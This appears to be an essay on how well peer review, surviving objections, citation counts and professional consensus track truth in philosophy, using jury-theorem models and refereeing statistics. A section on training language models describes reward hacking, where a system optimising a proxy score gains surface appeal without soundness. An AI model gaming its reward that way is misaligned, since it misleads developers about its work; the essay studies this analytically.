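# Peer review, consensus, citation and surviving objections as substitutes for outcomes in philosophy

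## What philosophers use in place of outcomes

Academic philosophers argue about questions such as what knowledge is, which acts are right and whether the will is free, and events hardly ever settle who was right. So they judge one another's work by other signs. The four most important are what referees think of a manuscript, whether an argument survives objections and counterexamples, how often later authors cite the work, and how opinion in the profession changes over the years. How well these signs track truth matters to philosophy and, lately, to artificial intelligence, because developers who want an AI system to reason well about philosophy need some way to score its attempts.

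### Checks that do not depend on approval

On 15 March 2018 a 174-foot span of an unfinished pedestrian bridge in Miami fell onto the road below and killed six people. An engineering firm had peer reviewed the design and approved it, but its approval had no effect on how much the span could carry. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida* traced the collapse to errors in the designers' calculations of load and capacity. It also listed the inadequate review, which had missed those errors, as a contributing cause.

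Weather forecasters get a gentler version of the same treatment. The US National Hurricane Center predicts the position of every Atlantic storm at intervals up to five days ahead. Once the season is over, its staff measure how far each prediction lay from where the storm went. For the 240 Atlantic forecasts of 2025, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give a mean error of 20 nautical miles at twelve hours and 162 at five days. They also compute a skill score,

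skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error,

where the baseline is a simple model that has no information about the current state of the atmosphere. Skill in 2025 ran from 52% at twelve hours to 72% at two days. The record of a storm's true path does involve some human smoothing, which can shift a position by five to ten miles or more, but the forecaster's reputation has no part in it. And the feedback is there to learn from: over the past couple of decades errors at one to three days have fallen by about 75%.

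For most of the history of mathematics, a proof counted as a proof once other mathematicians accepted it, but computers can now check proofs too. The Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a certain regular stacking, at about 74%, shows the limits of relying on acceptance. Samuel Ferguson and Thomas Hales completed a proof in 1998, but it relied so heavily on computer calculation that the referees could not certify all of it, and the full text appeared only in 2006. Hales then led a project to rewrite the argument for proof assistants, programs that accept a step only if it follows from stated axioms by fixed rules. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they corrected hundreds of small errors in the process. They rate such a formal proof as more reliable "by orders of magnitude" than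 one that has only been through peer review. They have an interest in the method, but they give a good reason, which is that the checking depends on a core program of a few hundred lines that experts have examined closely.

The check works the same way whoever wrote the proof. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. An unreleased model generated them, and each comes with a certificate in the proof assistant Lean. A sceptic still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses what mathematicians meant by the problem, but doesn't otherwise need to trust the author.

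Suppose a philosopher proposes that to know something is to have a justified true belief. Another replies with the case of a woman who reads the time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, yet she seems not to know what time it is. Such examples are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier. Although the case somewhat resembles a failed prediction, it counts against the analysis only because readers judge that the woman lacks knowledge. If they judged otherwise, no observable failure would show that they were wrong. Philosophers test theories of right action, such as "maximise net pleasure", in the same way, using judgments about imagined emergencies where one can save several people by killing one.

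Nor do the judgments about cases always win. As Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, describes the procedure, philosophers give intuitions real but limited weight, discard some of them, revise the theory, and hope to arrive at a "reflective equilibrium" in which principles and judgments fit. Two careful people can arrive at different ones. (Some parts of philosophy do meet outside checks. A proof assistant can verify a derivation in logic, and physics can refute a premise about time. The trouble is with the premises left over, which are usually the ones in dispute.)

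Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here for himself, compares philosophy with other kinds of thinking that are hard to grade. We can't yet score a forecast about the distant future, but we can score the same forecaster on short-term questions, or on older ones whose answers are now known. Philosophy, and ethics especially, never supplies such feedback. We can observe how philosophical thinking changes and where points of consensus form, but this doesn't show that the consensus is right. Carlsmith says such points "feel much less like 'ground truth'", the machine-learning term for the known correct answers that developers check a system against. Peer review, consensus, citation and surviving objections don't supply such answers.

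### The four signals

Referees give the earliest signal. An editor sends an anonymised manuscript to a few specialists, who recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. This is supposed to take weeks. In its *Instructions to Referees*, the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* asks for reports within a month. Referees for the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS) agree to report within four weeks, though its editors admit they cannot enforce the deadline.

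A referee's report is officially advice about publication. The Australasian Journal of Philosophy mainly asks its referees whether a submission achieves its aims and whether it is important for the journal to publish an article with those aims. Truth is secondary, though referees may also consider whether the main argument is cogent and whether the position is tenable overall. But the editors want a favourable report on any paper that meets the discipline's standards, even from a referee who thinks its view is wrong. They warn against recommending rejection merely because one has thought of an ingenious objection. An objection should block publication only if it is straightforward, most reasonable philosophers who know the topic would think of it, and the author has missed it.

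In *Information for Referees*, the editors of BJPS ask for an opinion on a paper's interest, originality, importance, competence and scholarliness, but not on whether its thesis is true. They tell rejected authors that at least five people took part in the decision, and that BJPS does not publish a paper just because it makes no mistakes or makes a correct and novel point. Part of the reason is limited space. Rob Rupert, one of the chief editors, explains in BJPS's *How to Read Rejection* that the quarterly receives close to 700 submissions a year. A manuscript for which both referees ticked "minor revision" may still be rejected if their comments show only that they found no major flaw. A rejection from such a journal is therefore weak evidence that the paper contains an error. An acceptance is better evidence that it doesn't, but the editors also select for what will interest their readers.

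Some philosophers would have referees worry even less about whether the argument works. Richard Yetter Chappell of the University of Miami complains that referees give too much weight to their own, often idiosyncratic, judgments about this. His article *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing*, published on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, lists questions he considers better, including how likely a paper is to be widely cited and whether anyone will still read it in a century. A referee who followed the list would be predicting citations, another substitute for outcomes. In the discussion below the article, Sydney Penner suggested that referees focus so much on objections because they can find one with little knowledge beyond the manuscript, whereas judging originality requires wide reading. Chappell conceded there that it is very hard to know how much influence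 the search for objections has.

An argument's or theory's record of withstanding published objections and counterexamples is its *dialectical survival*. No official body certifies this record. Anyone who publishes a reply adds to it, and it builds up over years or decades. Philosophers tend to take a long record as a sign that the premises and reasoning are sound. But an objection that referees rejected leaves no public trace, and a theory that nobody attacks survives by default. The same philosophers who rely on the record also have to judge whether a given reply disposed of an objection.

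Databases measure citation uptake by counting later authors' references to a paper, and a count needs some years before it means much. Formally, a citation records only that an author used, discussed or owed something to earlier work. A count most directly measures attention. Authors also cite papers to refute them, so a much-cited paper can be one that few of its readers believe.

Shifts in professional opinion are usually the slowest of the four signals. They build up through individual changes of mind, retirements and new appointments, and surveys such as those PhilPapers ran in 2009 and 2020 give rough estimates of them. No committee issues this signal, and it has no official meaning. Even so, writers on philosophical progress often assume that a field that makes progress will come to agree. Smith (2024) points out in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* that this assumption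 is sensible only if agreement is "a proxy for truth", since philosophers who came to agree on a falsehood would have made no progress. She thinks that on many philosophical questions agreement does not give even a preliminary reason to believe the view agreed upon.

### What "tracking truth" could mean

A *proxy* is something measurable that people use in place of the thing they care about, as schools use exam marks in place of understanding. All four signals can serve as proxies for truth, though not necessarily good ones, and it helps to have separate words for the ways they can fail.

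*Reliability* is how far independent judges of the same work agree. *Validity* is how far a judgment matches what it should measure, here truth or soundness. If two referees share a taste for elegant prose and judge manuscripts by that alone, they will agree without conferring, so their verdicts will be reliable but have little validity. (In logic, "valid" describes an argument whose conclusion follows from its premises.) A *selection effect* is a pattern produced by who enters or stays in a group, not by what its members learned there. Basketball players are tall because teams choose tall people, not because the game makes them grow. Similarly, if students who find a view absurd avoid the subfield that studies it, most specialists will hold the view, however good or bad the arguments for it are.

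For a realist, someone who thinks philosophical questions have answers that hold whatever anyone believes, tracking truth has a fairly exact meaning. A signal tracks truth if it is more likely to favour a thesis when the thesis is true than when it is false:

P(favourable signal | true) / P(favourable signal | false) > 1.

How much more often referees approve true theses than false ones matters as much as whether they do. Suppose, for illustration, that referees approve 10% of papers with a true thesis and 5% of papers with a false one. Approval then doubles the odds that a thesis is true. If only one in ten submitted theses is true, the odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, and more than four in five approved theses are still false. It would therefore be a bad idea to believe a thesis just because referees approved it, even though they approve true theses at a higher rate.

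Many philosophers doubt that every philosophical question has the kind of answer realists expect. Carlsmith, for example, is unsure that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to the question of whether using pigs in medical experiments is morally acceptable. People may still care a great deal which way it is extended, because the method is in some sense theirs, even if they could not describe it. He suspects that something similar holds outside ethics, for instance when scientific findings change people's picture of the world and they must decide whether an old concept still applies. On this reading, a signal tracks "truth" when it favours the conclusions that people would endorse after reflecting well.

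That target may sound easier to hit, since the signals and the target are now both made of human judgments. I doubt

 it, a careful anti-realist might answer, because what philosophers happen to think this year can be far from what they would endorse after reflecting well. There is also the matter of whose reflection counts, since Carlsmith allows that different people might refine the same values in different directions. And some failures are failures on either reading. A fallacy remains a fallacy, and a false factual premise remains false, whether or not the moral question at the end of the argument has a mind-independent answer.

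### When a signal becomes a reward

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further by scoring many of its answers and adjusting its internal numbers so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. These scores are the *reward signal*. A program can compute the score for a formal proof, but somebody has to judge an essay on free will.

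Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often gather a limited set, typically choices between two answers, and train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict them. Its predictions then serve as the reward signal. A reward model trained on referee reports, for example, would give high scores to papers resembling those the referees had liked. The truth of a paper's thesis would affect its score only to the extent that the referees had responded to it and the reward model had learned to predict that response.

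A further problem is the *Goodhart effect*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. When people optimise a proxy, its link to its target weakens. For example, citation counts might be a fair guide to influence until authors start citing their friends to raise those counts.

A small model shows how optimising for a score can weaken its link to soundness. Let a paper's score U be the sum of its soundness V and its surface appeal X, so that U = V + X, and let V and X vary independently, with the same bell-shaped distribution around an average of zero. Among papers that nobody wrote for the score, a paper with U = 2 has an expected soundness of 1 and an expected appeal of 1, so the score is still some evidence of soundness. Suppose a system then searches for whatever raises U. If appeal is easier to produce than soundness, the search will find appeal, and U can rise a lot while V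 stays the same. Carlsmith has a related worry that maximising a concept seems especially likely to drive it towards strange edge cases. He thinks it can help if an AI regulates its behaviour by a concept such as honesty without trying to be maximally honest.

We can therefore ask whether each signal tracks truth when nobody optimises for it, and whether it still does when developers train a system to maximise it. A signal that fails the first test has little to offer as a reward. Passing the first test doesn't show that a signal would pass the second, because the trained system may produce papers very different from those whose scores matched their soundness.

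The first question is also slightly idealised, because philosophers know what referees like and write accordingly. Every record the profession has left therefore comes from signals already under some pressure. This pressure is mild compared with the pressure in AI training. A philosopher finishes a handful of papers a year and usually also wants to be right, while a training run can score millions of answers and adjusts the system only to raise the score.

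## Mathematical models: when agreement is evidence of truth

When two referees approve a paper, or most specialists accept a view, their agreement may be good evidence or hardly any, depending on how often each of them is right and how independently they reached their verdicts. Mathematicians have worked out this relationship exactly for simple cases.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the best-known result in 1785. Suppose a jury votes on a fixed yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. Each juror has the same probability p, greater than one half, of voting correctly. The votes are also independent, so learning that one juror is right doesn't change the probability that another is. As the jury grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties), the probability that the majority is right increases and approaches 1.

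For an odd number n of jurors,

P(majority right) = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) over all k > n/2,

where k is the number who vote correctly and C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k jurors one can pick from n. If each juror is right 55% of the time, a majority of three is right about 57% of the time, a majority of 101 about 84%, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. The votes behave like tosses of a coin slightly weighted towards the truth. In a short run the wrong side often wins by luck, and in a long run it rarely does.

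The same arithmetic makes the majority less reliable than a single judge when each judge is slightly worse than chance. If each of 101 judges is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and with 1,001 judges it is almost never right. So a lopsided vote counts in favour of a view only if we have some reason to think that the voters are right more than half the time.

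Independence matters too. Suppose that half the time our 101 judges think separately, and half the time they all follow one shared school, which is itself right 55% of the time. Each judge, taken alone, is still right 55% of the time. But the majority is now right with probability

0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.55 ≈ 0.70.

Recruiting more judges helps only on the occasions when they think separately, so no number of them can raise the figure above 77.5%.

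Still, 70% is better than 55%, and this matters to a dispute about disagreement in philosophy. Some sceptics hold that we should suspend judgment on a question once we discover that others disagree with us. Their critics reply that the number of people on each side matters. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (2022) restates this reply as the claim that a group can be more likely to reach the correct view by majority rule than its members are on their own. That is true in the shared-school example, even though the judges are far from independent.

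### Why philosophers may fail the conditions

Judges who never speak to each other may still not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) attributes this to common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts and methods. If one judge is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to be misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. Two philosophers who have never met may have read the same papers as students and learned to test theories against imagined cases in the same way. If our intuition about the stopped clock is misleading, it probably misleads most philosophers.

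One natural repair is to hold the shared influences fixed and require only that the remaining differences between judges be independent, which is much more plausible. But the judges then have to beat chance under every set of shared influences, including the misleading ones, and that is harder than beating chance overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker theorem that avoids this dilemma by requiring only that judges face helpful circumstances at least as often as equally misleading ones. The majority still becomes more accurate as the group grows, but only up to the probability that the circumstances are helpful, leaving aside circumstances that push neither way.

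Suppose that in philosophy, shared intuitions favour the true answer on 60% of questions, and each philosopher is right 70% of the time on those. On the other 40%, shared intuitions favour a false answer, and each philosopher is right 30% of the time. The average philosopher is then right 54% of the time. The majority of a very large profession is right on 60% of questions, and adding more philosophers can't raise it above that. Both sorts of question produce the same 70–30 split of opinion, so nobody can tell from the size of a majority which sort of question it is.

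It is also unclear whether philosophers do better than chance on disputed questions. They do not get the feedback that hurricane forecasters get, so a philosopher with poor judgment about free will may never find out, and colleagues who share that poor judgment may well admire the work.

Very specific theses raise a further difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a climate panel that must judge whether the temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Even good judges will probably say no, and they will be wrong if it does. An analysis of knowledge with four carefully worded clauses seems to me similarly specific. Philosophers may be right to reject nearly all such analyses and, for the same reason, reject the correct one too.

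Philosophical questions often have more than two answers, but Christian List and Robert Goodin proved a version of the theorem that isn't limited to yes-or-no questions. In their version, each judge only needs to be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. Ambiguity is a bigger problem, because if half the voters take "free" to mean uncaused and the other half take it to mean uncoerced, they are voting on two different questions.

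The theorem needs a correct answer, though not necessarily the kind a realist believes in. A moral fact that a society has constructed would be enough, provided it existed before the vote. But someone who thinks the right answer is just whatever philosophers end up agreeing on can't use the theorem to support the majority, because the majority would be right by definition.

### What a referee's approval is worth

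Journals consult two or three referees, so the useful calculation is how much each verdict should change our confidence that a paper is sound. Suppose that 20% of the papers a journal receives are sound, and that referees approve 70% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, 200 are sound and 800 are not. One referee approves 140 of the sound papers and 240 of the unsound ones, so a paper with one approval has a 140 in 380 chance of being sound, or about 37%. A second, independent referee would approve 98 of those 140 and 72 of those 240, so two approvals raise the chance to 98 in 170, or about 58%.

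Each independent approval multiplies the odds of soundness by 0.7/0.3, and each independent rejection divides them by the same amount, so one of each leaves the chance of soundness at 20%, where it started. If the second referee would always give the same verdict as the first, the second approval adds no evidence. Referees who trained under the same supervisor might automatically share a verdict half the time and judge independently the other half. In that case, two approvals raise the chance of soundness only to about 43%.

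These imaginary referees are right 70% of the time, yet when they judge independently they agree on only 58% of papers. Two people who approved the same share of papers at random would agree on 53%. So weak agreement doesn't show that referees can't recognise sound work, but it does mean that a single verdict is a poor guide.

*Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers?* (Esarey 2017) uses a more detailed model, in which referees' opinions vary by degrees and correlate with each other. It simulates 50,000 papers and 500 readers. Three of the readers served as referees and a fourth as editor, and the journal accepted about 10% of submissions. Under every decision rule tested, most accepted papers fell outside the average reader's top 10%. A paper that the average reader ranked near the 80th percentile had a roughly even chance of acceptance.

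Active editing improved the selection of papers in Esarey's model. When the referees decided by majority vote, 11.7% of accepted papers fell below the 65th percentile in the average reader's ranking. The share was 1.4% when the editor first rejected every paper that seemed worse than the median and then went by the average of all four assessments. But Esarey defines a paper's quality as its place in the average reader's ranking, so his results show how well a few readers can predict the opinion of many, and all 500 readers could share the same mistake.

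### Leaving the verdict to the wider community

If a few referees are too noisy a sample, perhaps the whole profession should judge papers. In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, Heesen and Bright (2021) argue for abolishing review before publication, in the humanities as well as the sciences. Authors would post papers online when they thought them ready, and journals would later choose among them, after readers had had time to respond.

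Heesen and Bright's case rests partly on distinguishing two kinds of credit. An author gets short-run credit when a journal accepts the paper, and long-run credit when people cite it, give it prizes or put it in textbooks. Acceptance is partly a prediction by an editor and up to three referees that the community will take up the paper, whereas long-run credit is the actual uptake. They think long-run credit is the better estimate of a paper's value, because more people contribute to it and those people have had longer to think. They say a university that uses citation counts should look at citations to a researcher's own work instead of the journal's average, but they don't defend citation counts as such.

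Heesen and Bright reject the obvious reply that journals save readers time by sorting good papers from bad. They argue that a determined author can get almost anything through peer review somewhere, so any sorting would have to come from differences in journal prestige. In the sciences, however, high-ranking journals retract more papers than low-ranking ones and publish more exaggerated effect sizes. This evidence is hard to apply to philosophy, where papers seldom report effect sizes. Heesen and Bright also cite studies in which referees barely agree, and say we would expect more agreement if referees were detecting merit. That argument applies to philosophy, but it is weaker than it looks, because the imaginary referees above were fairly accurate and still agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

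Under Heesen and Bright's proposal, fashion would still influence authors, who would write with an eye to what their colleagues will notice and cite. Heesen and Bright don't claim otherwise. They also worry about the Matthew effect, the tendency of already famous people to get more than their share of credit. Junior authors can now gain attention by publishing in a leading journal, and they might lose that route. Heesen and Bright found no evidence on whether prestige helps an author more before publication or after it.

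A reply in the same journal, *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022), raises three drawbacks that the proposal leaves out. Changing the system would take effort, review before publication may prevent some biases, and the new system would leave many more papers to read. These points make it harder to claim that abolition has benefits and no known drawbacks, though they don't show that the present system is better on balance.

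Arvan, Bright and Heesen later gave a mathematical version of the argument in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review* (2025). They argue that anyone who defends refereeing as quality control already assumes that researchers are better than chance at recognising good articles and roughly agree on what makes an article of a given kind good. If their judgments are also independent, Condorcet's theorem applies, and more reviewers are better than fewer. Open review could supply more reviewers without extra work because public reviews would accumulate. Today, when one journal rejects a paper, the next normally starts again without the earlier reports.

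They prove two further theorems that are closer to what referees do. In one, each reviewer gives a numerical score with expected value q and variance σ². The average of n independent scores has the same expected value but a variance of σ²/n, so going from two reviewers to eight halves the typical error. The other theorem, which includes reasons, represents an article as a point in a space with one dimension for each feature, such as how widely the author generalises, and its quality as the height of a landscape above that point. Each reviewer sees the landscape shifted by a personal bias. If the biases are independent and average to zero, the combined landscape tends to get closer to the true one as reviewers are added, at least by the fairly crude measure of its centre of mass.

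In the theorem about scores, though, q is what reviewers would say on average. Adding reviewers therefore gives a better estimate of average opinion, which may or may not be right. The theorem about reasons assumes that biases average out, so it doesn't apply if most of the profession shares a prejudice.

*Crowd-sourced peer review* (Muller 2025) uses such a prejudice as a counterexample. In its model, established researchers favour work consistent with their own, and the chance that a revolutionary idea gets published falls towards zero as the jury grows. If each reviewer had a 30% chance of approving a revolutionary paper, for example, the paper would win a majority of three reviewers about 22% of the time, but almost never a majority of 101. A small jury's decisions are more erratic, which gives an unpopular paper a better chance of being accepted.

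Arvan and colleagues concede that their argument would fail if editors picked clearly better reviewers than the crowd provides, unless readers knew enough about each reviewer's competence to weight the reviews accordingly. If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 78% of the time. A crowd whose members are each right 55% of the time would need around sixty reviewers to match that.

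They doubt that editors have such an advantage, partly because studies find so little agreement among journal referees. They infer from agreement barely above chance that referees are right barely more than 50% of the time, but two independent judges who are each right 60% of the time agree on only 52% of cases. They also cite the philosopher Jason Stanley's report that leading journals repeatedly rejected four of his articles that later became some of the most cited in the field's top journals. This shows that the referees were wrong only if citations measure merit, which is part of what we want to find out.

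Open reviewers could also read each other's reviews, which threatens their independence. Arvan and colleagues are partly reassured by studies in which researchers predicted whether published experiments would replicate. Prediction markets, where traders can see what others think, did at least as well as private surveys. But those traders knew that the replication results would prove them right or wrong. Arvan and colleagues' example from philosophy is the reception of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, where critics and defenders argued until most agreed that the book was important but flawed in particular ways. This shows that philosophers will dispute each other's verdicts in public, but nobody can independently check the verdict they reached.

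### Conformity and dissent

A small amount of copying can cancel the advantage of a large group. In a classic model described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each judge copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise decides alone. Suppose everyone, including the leader, is right 55% of the time when deciding alone, and the others copy the leader 10% of the time. When the leader is wrong, only 0.9 × 0.55 = 49.5% of the others can be expected to vote correctly, so the majority of a large enough group will be wrong. When the leader is right, the majority will be right too. A very large profession would therefore be right 55% of the time, no more often than its leader.

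With 101 judges the loss is smaller, from 84% to about 74%. A very large group keeps its advantage as long as the probability of copying stays below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is each judge's probability of being right. This limit is higher for better judges, rising from about 9% for judges who are right 55% of the time to about 29% for judges who are right 70% of the time.

Some disagreement among referees may protect a field from error. Esarey cites an earlier simulation by Park, Peacey and Munafò in which subjectivity in reviewing helped to prevent researchers from herding towards a false conclusion too early. If referees differ enough, an unfashionable paper has a chance of finding one who likes it.

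Conformity also affects how outsiders should interpret a consensus. Dellsén's *Consensus versus Unanimity* compares cases where virtually every expert accepts a theory with cases where a few reject it or are unsure. According to a University of York notice for a talk, his model treats scientists as fallible and open to social influence. He concludes that a consensus with some dissenters is often stronger evidence for a theory than unanimity.

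A much cruder calculation shows how that could be. Twenty experts judge a theory that is as likely to be true as false. It is equally likely that they decide independently, each with a 70% chance of being right, or that they all copy one member who has the same chance. If all twenty accept the theory, they are almost certainly copying, because twenty independent judges would very rarely agree completely. Their verdict is then about as strong as evidence as one opinion, and the theory is about 70% likely to be true. If sixteen accept it and four reject it, they can't all be copying one person, and sixteen independent votes against four make the theory almost certainly true.

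The second half of that example is too favorable to philosophy. In a split of sixteen to four, the sixteen might all follow one school and the four another, which would leave only two independent opinions to count, not twenty. Philosophers' survey answers are seldom close to unanimous anyway, so it matters more whether members of the same camp reached their view separately.

In a related argument, Dellsén claims in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that if experts disagree about a given issue, outsiders have a positive reason to trust that they are justified in what they do agree on. This has some appeal, because people who readily contradict each other would probably also have contradicted the claims they agree on if they had found grounds to. Philosophers object readily, perhaps more than anyone, but that only helps if they can recognise mistakes.

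In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén argues that experts should weigh the evidence themselves where they can, rather than rely on what others say. A young philosopher who defers to a wiser colleague might well be right more often, but other people can then no longer count the two philosophers' opinions as independent evidence.

### The missing accuracy

Every calculation above assumes an accuracy, such as 55% or 70%. To measure philosophers' actual accuracy, we would need a set of disputed philosophical questions with known answers, and there isn't one. Testing philosophers on logic problems would give only weak evidence of their accuracy on disputed questions, even if they did well, because skill in logic has failed to settle those questions.

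Nor can we work the figure out from how often philosophers agree. On a yes-or-no question, two independent judges who are each right with probability p agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Two independent judges answering a yes-or-no question agree 58% of the time if each is right 70% of the time, and also if each is right 30% of the time. Even if we knew that philosophers judged independently, we could infer from their rate of agreement only how far their accuracy was from one half, not whether it was above or below.

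## Refereeing: how far judges agree and what sways them

We can measure how often two referees agree about the same paper and whether an author's name changes their verdict, even though we can't measure how often philosophy referees are right. The best experiments on both questions come from other fields, so we begin with what philosophy journals have disclosed about themselves.

### What philosophy journals report

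For *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity*, Lee and Schunn (2011) wrote to the editors of 25 general philosophy journals in 2009 and received 17 replies. The eleven journals that answered a follow-up question rejected about 92% of submissions on average, compared with 78% at leading psychology journals. The European Science Foundation's figures from 2011 are similar. About two-thirds of the philosophy journals shown in Daily Nous' *The “Insanely Low Acceptance Rates” of Philosophy Journals* accepted fewer than 10% of submissions, while in a 2013 comparison of several other fields the lowest median acceptance rate, in business, was above 20%. The philosopher Eric Schliesser complains there that such rates make publication a lottery for the people who need it most, and he wants journals to accept about 30%.

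More recent acceptance figures look even worse, though one is misleading. The Journal of Philosophy received 403 submissions in the first half of 2025 and had accepted one of them by 1 July. Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number* (2025) explains in a correction that this count omits 2024 submissions accepted in 2025, and that 108 of the 403 were still in progress. Figures from the journal Ethics better show what eventually happens to submissions. David Wallace pointed out in the discussion that it had accepted ten of the 510 papers it received in 2022, or 2%, by the time it had dealt with all but one.

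Many of these papers never reach a referee. The Journal of Philosophy's editors themselves rejected 192 of the 403, after 17 days on average. The rate of such "desk rejections" seems to vary a great deal between journals. In Lee and Schunn's survey, the editors who made them reported rates from 2% to 65%, with a mean of 22%.

Most of the people editors ask to referee say no. About twenty journals supplied usable figures in 2022 for Daily Nous' *A Little Rough Data About Journal Refereeing in Philosophy*, and on average specialists accepted about 40% of invitations. Almost all of those who accepted sent a report, except at one journal, where 10% to 20% did not. So a paper's referees are often not the editor's first choice, and they may judge it differently from the people who declined.

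A single report can also decide whether a paper is accepted. About 63% of the editors in Lee and Schunn's survey sometimes decided on the basis of one review. Negative reports had more influence than positive ones, since about 40% of editors said they never or rarely accept a paper that has received a negative report, while only 20% said they would not reject a paper that had a positive one. Suppose a journal uses two of the imaginary referees from the jury calculations, who approve 70% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones, and publishes only what both approve. It would reject 91% of the unsound papers but also 51% of the sound ones.

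Lee and Schunn also analyzed 423 reviews written for the Cognitive Science Society's 2007 conference, where philosophers and psychologists submit to the same venue. Reviews of philosophy papers contained about as many positive points as reviews of psychology papers, but 13% of the philosophy reviews included inflammatory criticism, compared with 7% of the psychology reviews. The conference had no quota, but it rejected about 41% of philosophy submissions and 20% of psychology submissions. Lee and Schunn suspect that a culture of negative evaluation is partly responsible. That may be true, but counts of harsh comments can't rule out the possibility that the philosophy papers were weaker or a worse fit for the conference.

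None of this evidence measures how often two philosophy referees agree. Controlled studies of refereeing in philosophy are scarce, and Lee and Schunn remarked in 2011 that the vast literature on peer review had notably excluded the field. The closest figure here comes from grant applications to the Australian Research Council. Agreement is measured on a scale where 0 means that two reviewers' scores have nothing in common and 1 means that they match. *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (Lee 2012) lists 0.21 for the social sciences and humanities together and 0.19 for the physical sciences. The similarity is surprising, because one might expect physicists to agree more than humanists about what good work looks like.

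### The same paper before two committees

Acceptance at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, counts for much the same as publication in a top journal in other fields. The organisers have twice taken about a tenth of the submissions and sent each paper to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran in 2014. Of the 166 papers that went through both reviews, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, or 26%.

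The 2021 experiment was larger, and its organisers didn't tell the reviewers about it. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. This sounds fairly good until one considers how much agreement is cheap. The committees accepted about 23% of papers each, and two committees that picked that many at random would disagree on only 35.1%. *Kappa* is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement:

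kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance) = 1 − 0.230/0.351 ≈ 0.345.

The committees' agreement was therefore about a third of the way from chance to perfect, or 31% of the way on the 2014 figures. Most of the papers they agreed on were ones both rejected. In 2021 each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted, so repeating the review would have changed about half the list of accepted papers.

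Some of those papers were borderline. Disagreement fell to 16.0% when Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded cases where a committee had marked its own decision as one that could go the other way. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. Authors did no better at ranking their own work. In a companion survey, co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time over which was better.

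*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of submissions to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, with no robust trend between 2017 and 2025. The estimate comes from the public scores of 36,113 submissions, without any duplicated reviews. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its method somewhat overstated agreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment, so it adds only modest support.

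Cortes and Lawrence also followed the 2014 papers over the next seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had almost no correlation with later citations (0.05, with a standard error of about the same size). Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, out of 1,264, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. However, accepted papers mostly had high scores, and a correlation tends to shrink when one of the two quantities varies little, so the contrast is less clear than it looks. A reviewer who cared only about whether a proof was correct might also well have ignored whatever later attracted citations.

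It is unclear how far these results apply to philosophy. NeurIPS papers usually report experiments, and at least three reviewers read and discuss each one. Philosophy journals often use only one or two referees, so a second set of referees should be less likely to reach the same decision, though an editor who reads the paper closely could partly make up for this.

### How low agreement limits accuracy

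Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel's 2010 meta-analysis of 48 studies of journal refereeing found similar results. Average agreement between referees was 0.34 on a correlation-type measure and 0.17 as a kappa. Larger studies in the meta-analysis tended to report less agreement, so a small study that reports high agreement deserves some suspicion.

Theoretical physics might be expected to do better, since a competent reader can often follow the whole argument on the page, much as in philosophy. Thelwall and Hołyst (2023), in *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers*, used scores from SciPost Physics, an online journal that makes its referees' ratings public. They calculated the intraclass correlation, which for two referees per paper is

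(variation between papers) / (variation between papers + variation between referees of the same paper).

The measure of agreement was 0.36 for originality, 0.39 for significance and 0.40 for rigour. Ideally, referees would agree much more about rigour than about originality, because whether a derivation works seems less a matter of taste. Still, 86% of the referees' scores on a six-point scale matched or differed by one point. But a one-point difference matters when most papers receive similar scores, and the measure will be low whenever the papers are of similar quality. For this reason alone, a philosophy journal that desk-rejects half its submissions would probably show little agreement among its referees.

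Agreement also limits how accurate a referee can be. Suppose a referee's score is the sum of two parts, one that other referees would share (S) and one peculiar to this referee (D). The reliability r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from S. If D has nothing to do with whether the paper is sound, then

correlation(score, soundness) = √r × correlation(S, soundness).

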